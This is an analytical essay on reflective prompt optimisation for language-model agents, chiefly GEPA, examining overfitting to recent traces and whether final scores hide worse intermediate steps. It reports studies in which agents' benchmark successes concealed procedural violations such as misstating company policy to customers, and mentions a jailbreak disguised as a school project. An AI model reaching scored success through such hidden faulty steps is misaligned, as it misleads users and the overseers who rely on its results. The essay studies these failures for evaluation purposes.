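# Prompt optimisation from agent traces: overfitting to recent runs and harm to intermediate reasoning

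## What it means for a rewritten prompt to overfit recent runs

Prompt optimisation means automatically rewriting the instructions that a language model receives along with a task. Much recent work on it concerns agents. An agent is one or more language models that work through a task in steps, often with tools. For example, an agent might search a collection of documents, read the results, search again, and then write an answer. The instructions it receives on every task are its system prompt. Many agents have several system prompts because they are divided into modules, each of which is a prompted step or sub-agent with its own instructions. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi et al., 2025) uses "compound AI system" as the umbrella term for these systems, which other authors call multi-agent systems, language model pipelines or language model programs.

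Each run of an agent leaves an execution trace, a written record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output. In a reflective optimiser, a language model called the reflector reads a few traces, diagnoses the failures in words and rewrites the prompt, starting from a seed prompt that is often just a line or two. A careful reader can often work out from the trace why a run failed, for example because the second search repeated the first, whereas a score of 0 shows only that it failed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), whose method several later experiments test, calls this implicit credit assignment, meaning that the reflector attributes the outcome of the whole run to the module responsible.

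Each rollout, meaning one run of the agent on one task during optimisation, costs money and takes time, so the reflector usually works from a handful. The tasks whose traces it reads before one rewrite form a minibatch. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used minibatches of three tasks. A prompt rewritten from so few traces might help the agent on other tasks too, or only on those three.

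Experimenters guard against overfitting by dividing their tasks into three sets. The reflector reads traces only from the training tasks. The optimiser chooses among candidate prompts using their scores on a validation set, whose tasks the reflector never reads. The held-out test set is used only at the end, to compare the chosen prompt's score with the seed prompt's. The difference between those scores, on tasks the optimiser never saw, is the prompt's transfer. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) enforces this division strictly by showing its optimiser individual training cases but only aggregate scores for the rest. The paper's reason is that automated optimisation without constraints "tends to overfit to examples".

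What the three sets have in common is the kind of score. Agrawal and colleagues define the goal as finding the prompts that maximise the average, over tasks, of

μ(Φ(x), m)

where x is the task, Φ(x) is the agent's final output, m is whatever the evaluator needs to judge it (a correct answer, a rubric, a set of unit tests), and μ returns a number between 0 and 1. No search query or plan appears in that expression. The reflector reads the intermediate steps, and it may even receive feedback on them, but a candidate prompt survives or dies by its final score.

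The idea developed over about two years, on models long since superseded. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a reflection on its own failed run and tried the same task again with the note in memory, which usually held only the last one to three notes. The note was meant to fit that task, since the agent faced no other. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) worked on prompts that had to serve many inputs. Its method, ProTeGi, collected a prompt's errors on a minibatch, had a model criticise the prompt based on those errors, and edited the prompt to address the criticism. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which gave the optimising model earlier prompts with their scores and a few example tasks, but no traces. *MetaReflection* (2024) returned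 to reflections on single tasks and distilled them into general instructions. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) passed written criticism backwards through systems of several model calls. It also separated two problems: improving a single answer, as Reflexion had done, and improving a prompt that must generalise, as ProTeGi had done. GEPA followed in 2025 and worked from full traces of multi-module systems.

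### Three claims inside one suspicion

The suspicion that such a method overfits recent runs contains three claims.

1. The rewritten prompt contains material specific to the runs that the reflector has just read.
2. The agent's intermediate steps (its searches, plans or lines of reasoning) get worse.
3. The final score does not show that they got worse.

In some agents, overfitting to recent runs may harm intermediate reasoning even as the score rises. The reflector could copy facts from a few runs into the prompt, and the agent could then rely on those facts and search less carefully. The score would still rise if the facts happened to answer the current questions. Each part of this explanation needs its own measurement, because evidence for one part is not evidence for the rest.

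You can mostly tell whether a prompt contains run-specific material by reading it. In an early example from Pryzant and colleagues, the starting prompt told the model to detect jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to break through an AI system's protections. The model missed one that asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. One step later, their method, ProTeGi, produced a prompt for classifying whether a message "is related to child grooming". With that prompt, the model would presumably catch the message it had missed, but it would no longer be looking for jailbreaks. This was one of many candidates, and the selection stage is meant to discard such candidates.

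Most cases are subtler. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two example rules for an object-counting task. One is to list every item before giving the total, and the other is to count tomatoes as vegetables whenever the input mentions them. The paper defines a rule's scope as its average relevance, from 0 to 1, across the task's inputs. The tomato rule has very low scope. It may be correct, but it takes up space in the prompt on every question that doesn't mention tomatoes.

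Finding such material in a prompt doesn't show that it affects the agent. Testing that requires deleting the material and running the agent again, or at least scoring the agent on the tasks the material came from. Lumer and colleagues did the latter with a research agent. Copied training answers made up 52% of one of its optimised prompts and 39% of the other, but they did not increase the agent's reward, even on the questions they answered.

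The choice of new tasks matters too. A fact about a company can help with any other question about that company, so a test set on the same topics may credit copied material as though it were skill. Fu and colleagues make the general point that a prompt can go on performing well on unseen tasks from the original source while it fails on harder or slightly different ones. Their summary number is the generalisation gap,

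Δ(p; D′) = L_D′(p) − L_train(p)

which is the loss (roughly, the error rate) of prompt p on a new kind of task D′, minus its loss on the training tasks. A prompt overfits, on their definition, when optimisation lowers the training loss while the gap grows.

By that definition, a prompt can overfit and still improve on new tasks. If the training loss falls by ten points and the gap grows by four, the prompt has overfitted, but its loss on new tasks has still fallen by six points. Yang and colleagues reported a similar result with OPRO, though their test questions were of the same kind as the training ones. Training accuracy was often 5% to 20% above test accuracy, but test accuracy was still mostly above that of prompts written by people. Evidence that a prompt overfits therefore doesn't show that it does harm on new tasks; only transfer bears on that. Harmful overfitting does occur. *STEVE*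 (2026) describes how several rounds of rewriting from hard failures alone add very specific instructions that may fix those failures but leave the prompt brittle on simpler problems. Tasks that the agent solved before such a change and fails after it are regressions, and an average score can rise even when there are many of them.

None of this measures intermediate steps. Showing that a rewrite made steps worse requires scoring them before and after it. Scoring a search module can be as simple as counting the questions for which it returned the needed documents, but scoring plans and tool calls takes judgement. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) supplies human labels for individual agent steps (+1 for correct, 0 for neutral, −1 for incorrect) and notes that standard agent benchmarks report only whether the whole task succeeded. It is designed to test how well models judge steps, but labelling one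 agent's steps in the same way under its old and new prompts would directly test the claim that rewriting damages them. FAPO partly addresses this by recording every step's output, which lets its optimiser trace a wrong answer to retrieval, reasoning or formatting.

Few people do this, and there are reasons for that. *ADOPT* (2025) points out that in a multi-step pipeline, labels are usually available only for the final result, and that changing one step's prompt alters what later steps receive. These altered inputs complicate any before-and-after comparison. If the answering module looks worse after the search module's prompt is rewritten, the cause may be entirely the search results. A clean test would run one module's old and new prompts on the same recorded inputs.

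To show that the final score conceals worse steps, an experimenter needs to measure both the score and step quality on the same runs, and find that the score holds steady or rises while step quality falls. If worse steps lower the score instead, the damage is visible and the optimiser will probably discard the candidate prompt.

There is good evidence that final scores can miss bad steps. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a language model to audit full transcripts from three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. Between 27% and 78% of the successes that the benchmark reported concealed violations of procedure, such as misstating the company's policy to the customer. These agents had not been through an optimiser, so the study leaves open whether rewriting prompts makes steps worse. *trajectory-judge* (2026) offers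 a way to check any agent for bad steps that the final answer hides. It uses one model judge that sees only the goal and the final answer, and another that sees every thought, tool call and observation and follows the rule that a right answer reached the wrong way "is still a failure". Running both judges at each stage of an optimisation would show whether their verdicts increasingly differ. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) plots a similar divergence, in models that handle images and text, between accuracy and the share of responses whose reasoning is correct and agrees with the answer. The cause there was reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, so the study is more useful as a template for testing prompt rewriting than as evidence about it.

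### Shorter reasoning and lucky candidates

Two other things can be mistaken for this failure. One is a drop in how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, which does not by itself show that the reasoning has been damaged. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to reason more briefly and measured faithfulness, meaning how far the written reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but in one setting it rose from 29.8% to 33.1% even though the text shrank by 65%. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with how consistent the model's answers had become (0.87) than with length (0.46).

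That result also came from training, but an experiment that used a prompt to lengthen the reasoning points to the same conclusion. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested a prompt that required a model to justify each step of its reasoning on 100 sentiment-classification items. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the measure of how much the model's answers depended on those steps barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. Length was not a sign of better reasoning there, and a shorter text alone is weak evidence that reasoning has got worse. Better evidence would be an increase in wrong steps, or in missing steps that the task needs.

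Luck can also look like overfitting. Agents' results vary from run to run and validation sets are small, so the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to owe part of its score to chance. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) classes this selection noise as adaptive overfitting, because repeatedly scoring candidates on one small set and keeping the best inflates the winner's score. The term can mislead here, since the winning prompt may contain nothing specific to any task. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) therefore call the gap between apparent and held-out gains a descriptive indicator, not a direct measure of overfitting. Repeating the runs on the same tasks will shrink an advantage that came from lucky runs, while an advantage that came from copied answers will remain on those tasks but disappear on new topics.

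### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an agent has one module that retrieves documents and another that answers the question. With the seed prompts, retrieval finds the evidence for 60% of questions. The answering module is right 90% of the time when it has the evidence and 20% of the time when it has to guess, so the final score is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 62%.

A reflective optimiser then rewrites both prompts. Retrieval now finds the evidence for only 50% of questions. When the answering module has the evidence, it is right 95% of the time, slightly more often than before. Without the evidence it is right 50% of the time, far more often than before, because its prompt now contains facts from the training topics.

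| | Evidence found | Right with evidence | Right without evidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Rewritten prompts, training topics | 50% | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Rewritten prompts, new topics | 50% | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |

On the training topics, the score rises by 10.5 points even though retrieval falls by 10 points. This candidate would also score higher on a validation set covering the same topics. On new topics the copied facts are useless, so the 50% falls back to 20% and the agent scores 4.5 points lower than it did at the start.

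The copied facts also weaken the pressure to repair retrieval. Under the seed prompts, finding the evidence raises the chance of a right answer by 70 points. Under the new prompts, the gain is 45 points on the training topics, because the agent can often answer without the evidence. The lost retrieval therefore lowers the final score by 4.5 points on the training topics and by 7.5 points on new topics, which are not used in optimisation.

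All three claims hold in this case, but with slightly different numbers, some can hold without the others. If retrieval stays at 60% and the copied facts remain, the score is 77% on the training topics and 65% on new ones. The prompt is full of run-specific material, but no step is worse and the agent still beats its starting point on both. If the facts are removed and retrieval falls to 50%, the score is 57.5% on every topic, and the problem is visible from the score alone.

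The 50% without evidence could instead come from a general improvement, perhaps an instruction that helps the model use what it already knows. The score would then be 72.5% on new topics too, so there would be no overfitting, even though retrieval had got worse. Final scores on even a carefully chosen held-out test set would not reveal the decline. Whether the decline matters depends on whether users want right answers or answers they can check against a document.

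## How GEPA rewrites prompts, and its results on multi-step question answering

In the invented example, retrieval got worse while the final score rose. GEPA's best-known prompt is also for a search step, but in that case the reflector received feedback on the search itself, and the search seems to have improved.

The prompt belongs to an agent that Agrawal and colleagues ran on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent searches with the original question, summarises the results, writes a second query, searches again, summarises the new results and answers. Each round of searching is called a "hop". Four modules have their own prompts: the one that writes the second query, the two that summarise and the one that answers.

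### The loop

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of candidates. A candidate is a complete set of prompts, one for each module. At first the pool holds only the seed prompts, which GEPA scores on every validation task. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool, by a rule explained below.
2. Choose one of the parent's modules, taking them in turn.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch of training tasks, and keep the traces, the scores and any written feedback.
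4. Have the reflector read the chosen module's inputs, outputs and reasoning in those runs, together with the feedback, and write a new prompt for that module. The other modules keep their prompts.
5. Run the changed agent on the same minibatch. If its average score is no higher than the parent's, discard it.
6. Otherwise add the new candidate to the pool and run it on every validation task.

When its rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. The paper's experiments used minibatches of three tasks, which is also the default size in *GEPA in depth*, the guide to running GEPA in DSPy, a software framework for programs built from language model calls.

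The reflector follows a short, fixed instruction to infer the task and write down all "niche and domain specific factual information about the task", because the agent may not have that information later. It should also include any strategy the agent used that would generalise. Some tasks need niche facts every time. For example, an agent that writes code for an unusual chip has to know which functions the chip supports. But the reflector must determine for itself whether a fact applies to the task in general or only to one of the three examples it is given.

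The written feedback comes from the evaluator. A compiler, for example, produces error messages before the result is reduced to a score, and GEPA passes these messages on. The evaluator can also comment on a single module. At each stage of a HotpotQA question, it lists the relevant documents that the agent has not yet found. It can do this only because the relevant documents for each question have been labelled. DSPy lets users grade each module separately, but most users return the same overall score for every module.

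Each rewrite starts from the parent prompt's text, so lessons accumulate over successive rewrites. A fault in the seed prompt, such as asking for the answer before the reasoning, can also persist through them.

### Choosing parents and merging them

GEPA chooses which candidate to rewrite from a Pareto set. To build this set, it finds the best score that any candidate has reached on each validation task and keeps every candidate that holds at least one of these best scores. It then removes any candidate that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Agrawal and colleagues also tried always rewriting the candidate with the best average score, but the search tended to find one improvement early and then fail to improve on it for the rest of the run.

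Here are three invented prompts with their scores on three validation tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Prompt C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

Prompt A scores best on task 2 and ties with C for best on task 1, while B scores best on task 3. GEPA drops C because A matches or beats it on every task. It then picks a parent prompt at random, weighting each prompt by the number of tasks on which it is best, so A has a two in three chance and B has one in three. A search that always picked the prompt with the highest average score would never pick B, and would lose whatever makes B better on task 3.

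The filter is much looser than this on real tasks. If an evaluator marks each answer right or wrong, ties are very common, and a candidate usually stays eligible as long as it solves a task that the other candidates miss. A prompt that fits a few odd tasks can therefore keep being used to generate new prompts. This is deliberate, because the odd tasks may hold a useful lesson, but it means the Pareto set keeps narrow prompts as well as good ones.

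GEPA's software also reports a "frontier" score, which assumes the best prompt could be picked for each task separately. In the table, that score would be 0.90, although no single prompt averages more than 0.63. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a large difference between the two as a sign that the search has found several strategies but not yet combined them. Part of the difference may also be luck, since the frontier score can rise but never fall as more candidates are tried on each task.

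GEPA can merge two candidates that descend from a common ancestor along separate lines, comparing them module by module. Where only one line has changed a module's prompt, the merged candidate takes the changed version. Where both have changed it, the merged candidate takes the version from the higher-scoring parent. If one line has improved the query writer and the other the answering module, the merged candidate gets both improvements. However, it can perform worse than either parent because these versions of the modules have never worked together before. The experiments allowed at most five merges per run.

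### The prompt for the second search

The seed prompt for the second query was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Here summary_1 is the summary of what the first search found. The prompt doesn't tell the model that a search has already taken place, or that the new query should find something different. A model could reasonably rephrase the question and retrieve much the same documents.

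The list of missing documents makes that mistake visible. From the examples and feedback, the reflector inferred that first-hop documents often cover only one of the things the question is about. It also inferred that the missing documents often concern something connected or broader, which the summary mentions but the question doesn't ask about directly. It included both points in the rewritten prompt for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

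The prompt then explains the module's place in the system and gives it a procedure. The module should look in the summary for people, places or topics that the first search did not cover, pick one that could hold the missing fact, and name it in a precise query. It should not paraphrase the question or search for what the summary already contains. In one example, the question is about the population of a region, and the first search found only a small civil parish within it. The query should then name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

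The Madeira example presumably comes from a training question, so the prompt contains details from particular runs. But it illustrates a rule that applies to nearly every two-hop question, and the prompt would still state that rule if the example were deleted.

HotpotQA scores only the final answer, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent searched better. A second benchmark, HoVer, gives more direct evidence because it scores retrieval, which is an intermediate step in HotpotQA. An agent of similar design, with up to three hops and two query writers, checks claims against several Wikipedia articles. Its score depends on whether its queries retrieve all the documents that each claim requires. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the score from 35.3 to 52.3 out of 100. With GPT-4.1 mini, the score rose from 46.3 to 51.7, or to 56.7 with merging. On 300 test claims, a rise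 of 5 points could be luck, but one of 17 points almost certainly isn't. Here, reflection aimed at an intermediate step improved that step, most clearly for the weaker model.

Better searching probably explains only part of the gain on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 38 to 69. GEPA also rewrote the answering module's prompt to ask for the shortest possible answer, such as a nickname alone instead of a sentence containing it, or a type of company without its nationality. These are largely conventions about phrasing, and learning them can turn a correct but wordy answer into one that the evaluator accepts. Answer scores rose by 31 points, while retrieval scores on the related benchmark rose by 5 to 10, which suggests that these conventions mattered a good deal.

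### Results against training and another optimiser

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two other methods. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights but not its prompts. MIPROv2 is a prompt optimiser that searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. They gave GEPA roughly as many rollouts as MIPROv2 on each task, and gave GRPO 24,000.

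The other two of the original four benchmarks were IFBench and PUPA. IFBench tests whether a model obeys exact constraints on its output, such as using a certain word at least three times. In PUPA, a trusted model rewrites a user's request so that an outside model can help without learning anything personal about the user. The PUPA score combines the quality of the final response with the amount of personal information leaked to the outside model, so it also partly reflects an intermediate step.

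These are the scores on the held-out test sets:

| | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, seed prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.9 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 55.1 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |
| GEPA with merging | 64.3 | 28.2 | 51.7 | 86.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, seed prompts | 38.0 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 52.7 |
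| MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| GEPA | 69.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 94.5 | 67.0 |
| GEPA with merging | 65.7 | 56.0 | 56.7 | 96.5 | 68.7 |

In the first preprint, which covered these four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA beat GRPO by 10% on average and by up to 20%. They added two sets of maths problems, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, in the version published at ICLR 2026. Across all six tasks, GEPA's average lead is 6 percentage points and its largest is 19. If the results on the first four tasks did not change, the lower average implies that GEPA did slightly worse than GRPO on the two maths sets taken together.

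Both versions also claim that GEPA beats MIPROv2 by more than 10 points, and the final one gives a 12-point lead on AIME-2025 as an example. Those figures reflect GEPA's better tasks. Across the four tasks in the table, its average lead without merging was 6.2 points with Qwen3 8B and 7.3 with GPT-4.1 mini.

The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO also comes from the most favourable task, IFBench. GEPA found its best prompt there after 678 rollouts, but that prompt beat GRPO by only 2.7 points. On HotpotQA, where GEPA led by 19 points, it needed 6,438 rollouts, a little over a quarter of GRPO's budget. GRPO barely changed the HotpotQA score, and its runs trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA). Agrawal and colleagues expect training the weights to work better when data and rollouts are plentiful. Their results make a good case for rewriting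 prompts when rollouts are limited, a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

The comparison with the seed prompts is more relevant to overfitting than the comparison with either rival. HotpotQA's questions cover all of Wikipedia, so an answer copied from one training question would help with hardly any of the 300 test questions. The gains of 20 and 31 points over the seed prompts must therefore come from more general content that transferred to new questions, even if the prompts also contained run-specific material.

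### Validation scores, test scores and prompt length

The paper also measures generalisation as each optimiser's final test score minus its best validation score. Earlier work had found that worked examples held up better on test questions than rewritten instructions. Agrawal and colleagues found the reverse, with scores dropping less for GEPA's instructions. They suggest the reason is that newer models are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own output.

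On most of the tasks, validation and test questions come from the same source. The comparison can therefore reveal a prompt that scored well on the validation set by chance, but not one that depends on features both sets share. IFBench is the exception, because its 58 test constraints appear in neither the training nor the validation set, and the results there are much less even. GPT-4.1 mini gained 5 points, or 8 with merging. Qwen3 8B gained less than 2, which could easily be due to chance with only 294 test questions. With merging, it scored almost 9 points below its seed prompts.

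The merged candidate behind that fall must have scored at least as well as the seed prompts on the validation constraints, because the seed prompts are always in the pool and GEPA returns the candidate with the highest validation average. It then did far worse on new constraints. The paper attributes this to the timing of merges, which used settings shared by both models. But the score fell similarly, to 30.4, with no merging when the parent was always the candidate with the best average. Ordinary GEPA, which chooses parents from a Pareto set, scored 38.6. Over all four tasks, choosing parents this way raised Qwen3 8B's score by 6.4 points. That is good evidence that variety among parents helps, although it comes from one model, and even ordinary GEPA gained little over the seed prompts on new constraints.

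Length can also be a sign of overfitting, since prompts filled with details from past runs tend to be long. GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. The paper's overall comparison is unclear, because it describes them in one place as about 33% shorter and in another as less than 33% of the size. Either way, the comparison favours GEPA, because most of MIPROv2's length comes from its worked examples. GEPA's prompts are much longer than their own seeds. The one-line seed for the second search grew to several hundred words. GEPA's developers say the method does not aim for brevity, though users can add a length penalty to the score.

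### Where overfitting can enter

The minibatch test in step 5 offers little protection against overfitting, because it reuses the three tasks whose traces the reflector has just read. A prompt that simply contained the answers to those tasks would pass. By default, DSPy also doesn't show the reflector tasks on which the agent already scored perfectly. This is meant to avoid changing behaviour that works, but it gives the reflector little information about that behaviour. STEVE warns that rewriting prompts from failures alone can produce brittle rules.

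GEPA's prompts can keep material specific to the runs they were built from. Besides advice on phrasing, the HotpotQA answering prompt for GPT-4.1 mini includes three questions with their answers, one of them about the company Zipcar. GEPA's developers regard such copying as normal in early rounds, and say that later rounds turn it into general rules and make the prompts more concise. But the successive PUPA prompts printed in the paper grew longer and more specific. The first rewrite, which was fairly general, brought most of the improvement, raising the validation score from 82.3 to 91.0. The score then rose slowly to 94.7 over the later rewrites. One of the later prompts, though meant to keep personal details out of a message, names a person and a place from training queries as examples of what to remove. To prevent this, users can give the reflector an extra rule against copying specific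 values.

Full validation is a much stronger check, but it is open to selection noise because the same scores decide which candidates become parents, which merges go ahead and which candidate wins. On HotpotQA, 737 of the 6,438 rollouts used training tasks, and the other 5,701 are enough to run 19 candidates through all 300 validation tasks. If 19 prompts were equally good, with a true score of about 60%, the highest-scoring one would appear roughly 5 points better than it was, or less, since they all face the same questions. That error could lead GEPA to pick the wrong prompt among close rivals, but it could not produce a 20-point gain on a separate test set.

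Smaller validation sets are riskier. The blog post *GEPA is Better Than You Think* describes a run in which accuracy on the selection tasks rose from 48% to almost 80% while test accuracy did not change. The post then describes a remedy tried on competition maths problems, with 45 tasks used to guide the search and 30 others used only to choose the final prompt. Over five runs, the prompt chosen this way solved an average of 23.4 of 30 test problems, against 22.2 for the one GEPA would have returned. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and the choice was among only seven prompts, but the reasoning behind the extra set is sound.

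If users don't supply a separate validation set, DSPy uses the same tasks for training and validation, which removes the strongest safeguard against overfitting. GEPA's developers warn that the method then tends to overfit. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately used the same tasks for both when they had GPT-4o write code for AMD chips. Overfitting was harmless there because they only wanted to solve those particular tasks. The code's average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4% to 31% when GEPA could choose the best result for each task, and to 27% with one prompt for all of them.

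The reliance on a single final score is harder to fix with more data. On HotpotQA, GEPA doesn't use the list of missing documents when it selects prompts, so it could keep a query prompt that finds fewer of the relevant documents, as in the invented example. The rewritten answering prompt makes this easier because it tells the model to use its own knowledge when the summaries are incomplete or seem wrong. The evaluator already identifies the missing documents to write its feedback, so counting them before and after optimisation would take almost no extra work.

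## A maths prompt that asked for the answer before the reasoning

*Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GEPA repeatedly rewrote a seed prompt without fixing a fault in it. The task was GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths word problems, and the agent was a single call to Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The seed prompt put the field for the final answer before the field for the working. GEPA rewrote the prompt to request more careful working but never changed the order, and accuracy on 1,319 test questions fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. When Liu and colleagues swapped the two fields by hand, the seed prompt scored 85.59% without optimisation.

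### Why the order matters

The seed prompt contradicts itself. Its opening sentences ask for a step-by-step solution and then the answer, but it also requires a JSON object (text with named fields) in which `final_answer` comes before `solution_pad`, the field for the working.

Most language models write one token, a word or piece of a word, after another, and each token can depend only on the text before it. Call the question q, the working r and the answer a. When the working comes first, the probability of the whole output is

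p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

and when the answer comes first, it is

p(a | q) · p(r | q, a)

In the second expression, the answer's probability doesn't depend on r. The model has to answer from the question alone, and the working that follows can only justify that answer. In the paper's illustration, a model answers 8 when the correct answer is 6, and then writes that 2 × 3 = 8.

Other experiments give similar figures for answering without reasoning. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked Qwen2.5 7B for the answer first and got about 23% on GSM8K. Across their three benchmarks, putting the answer first cut accuracy in relative terms by up to 67% for that model, but by no more than 14% for LLaDA, a diffusion model that refines its whole output in parallel. This supports the explanation that the harm comes from writing left to right. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in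 *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, began the answer for 29 open models and cut them off after a few words. Average accuracy was between 22.8% and 25.1%, depending on the wording of the request. The defective seed's 23.81% is therefore roughly what one would expect from a model that cannot reason before answering.

The defect matters this much only because Liu and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it starts its reply. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch thinking off. But the same problem can arise in agents that act through tools. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, an older small model, answered 51% of hard maths problems correctly when it had to reply in JSON, but only 10% when it had to reply with a function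 call, because it then wrote only the call's arguments and no reasoning.

### Ten rewrites that left the order alone

Liu and colleagues gave GEPA 500 rollouts, minibatches of eight tasks, and 50 tasks each for training and validation. The reflector was Qwen3 8B. In the run they print, this paid for ten rewrites. Four failed the minibatch test, and the other six went on to full validation:

| Prompt | Rewritten from | Main additions | Validation score |
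|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | – | 26% |
| Rewrite 2 | Seed | Read phrases precisely, check arithmetic, show every step | 36% |
| Rewrite 4 | Rewrite 2 | Rules for time differences and percentage reductions | 38% |
| Rewrite 7 | Seed | Identify variables, outline steps, cross-check | 28% |
| Rewrite 8 | Seed | Rules for discounts and averages, and a sample output | 22% |
| Rewrite 9 | Seed | Number the steps and end the working with the answer | 28% |
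| Rewrite 10 | Rewrite 8 | Rules for currency and phrases such as "half as many" | 24% |

All six keep `final_answer` first. Rewrite 8 reinforces this order with a sample output that puts the answer, "20", before the explanation of how late someone was for a bus. Rewrite 9 has the model state the answer at the end of its working, after it has already given it in `final_answer`.

The rewrites also contain material from particular training problems. Rewrite 2 includes two characters' test scores and a count of mouse pups eaten. Rewrite 7 has an instruction to check feasibility with "maximum weight capacity in Example 6". "Example 6" presumably refers to a problem in the reflector's minibatch, which the agent never sees.

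Similar material did no visible harm when the prompt asked for the reasoning before the answer. Starting from the repaired seed, GEPA wrote a prompt that defines "five times more" as five times the original amount but multiplies by six in its worked example. That prompt scored 88% on validation, against 86% for the repaired seed. On the test set, GEPA's chosen prompt scored 86.53%, about a point above its seed. In this task, letting the model reason before answering mattered far more than keeping run-specific clutter out of its prompt.

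### How much of the fall could be chance

The fall from 23.81% to 13.50% is about seven standard errors with 1,319 test questions, which is much too large to come from the choice of questions. But it was measured in only one optimisation run, with one random seed, and GEPA's results vary between runs.

*When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) measured this variation by repeating GEPA with different random seeds. Test scores had a standard deviation of about 3 to 5 points on the noisier tasks. A ten-point fall would therefore be unusual but possible, although the study used different tasks and models. The study also repeated some settings in which Qwen3 8B had done disastrously with merging, and the new runs came within a few points of ordinary GEPA.

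The other two runs suggest that GEPA left accuracy roughly where it was. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reflector with GPT-4o mini, GEPA's prompt scored 23.43%, almost exactly the same as the seed. The seed seems to come from a maths adapter that an outside contributor wrote for GEPA's software. GEPA's documentation for that adapter reports a rise from 18% to 23% on GSM8K with the same two Qwen3 models and the same budget, though the scoring was more lenient and a five-point rise could be noise.

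The printed run makes the fall harder to explain. Its best prompt, rewrite 4, got 19 of 50 validation questions right. A prompt with a true accuracy of 13.5% would do that well less than once in 10,000 tries, so lucky selection is not a plausible explanation. Overfitting to the training problems doesn't explain the gap either, because the validation and test questions both come from GSM8K and the reflector had read neither set. Perhaps the 13.50% came from a different run, or the test scoring treated the new prompt's output differently. I would not treat this as an example of overfitting that lowered a test score.

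It is safer to conclude that GEPA started more than 60 points below what the model could do, and two different reflectors failed to close the gap. The rewrites did not break the reasoning, which was useless from the start. The final score did not conceal the problem either, since 24% on grade-school maths is very poor for this model. The diagnosis failed because the reflector responded to wrong answers and faulty arithmetic by requesting better arithmetic in a field that could not affect the answer.

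### Four proposed limitations

Liu and colleagues use the case to argue that reflective optimisers have four general weaknesses. These are their main results, as percentages of test questions answered correctly. They gave GPT-4.1 mini each of the 30 competition maths problems in AIME 2025 five times. The minimal seed is a one-line prompt for a JSON object containing only the final answer.

| Task and seed | No optimisation | GEPA | VISTA |
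|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, defective seed | 23.81 | 13.50 | 87.57 |
| GSM8K, repaired seed | 85.59 | 86.53 | 87.34 |
| GSM8K, minimal seed | 20.67 | 21.68 | 85.67 |
| AIME, defective seed | 38.67 | 44.00 | 46.00 |
| AIME, repaired seed | 40.00 | 39.33 | 46.67 |
| AIME, minimal seed | 40.00 | 42.00 | 44.00 |

VISTA is their own optimiser, described below.

The "seed trap" means that a bad seed confines the search to bad prompts. The GSM8K results support this well, because GEPA finished above 86% from one seed and below 22% from the other two. However, the search included only ten rewrites, and validating six of them used most of the budget.

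On AIME, the seed made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard problems are less sensitive to the structure of the prompt. I think it's more likely that GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning before the JSON object, since it could hardly have solved 40% of these problems with the minimal seed by writing only the answer. Models often do this. When Ariel and colleagues told theirs not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long.

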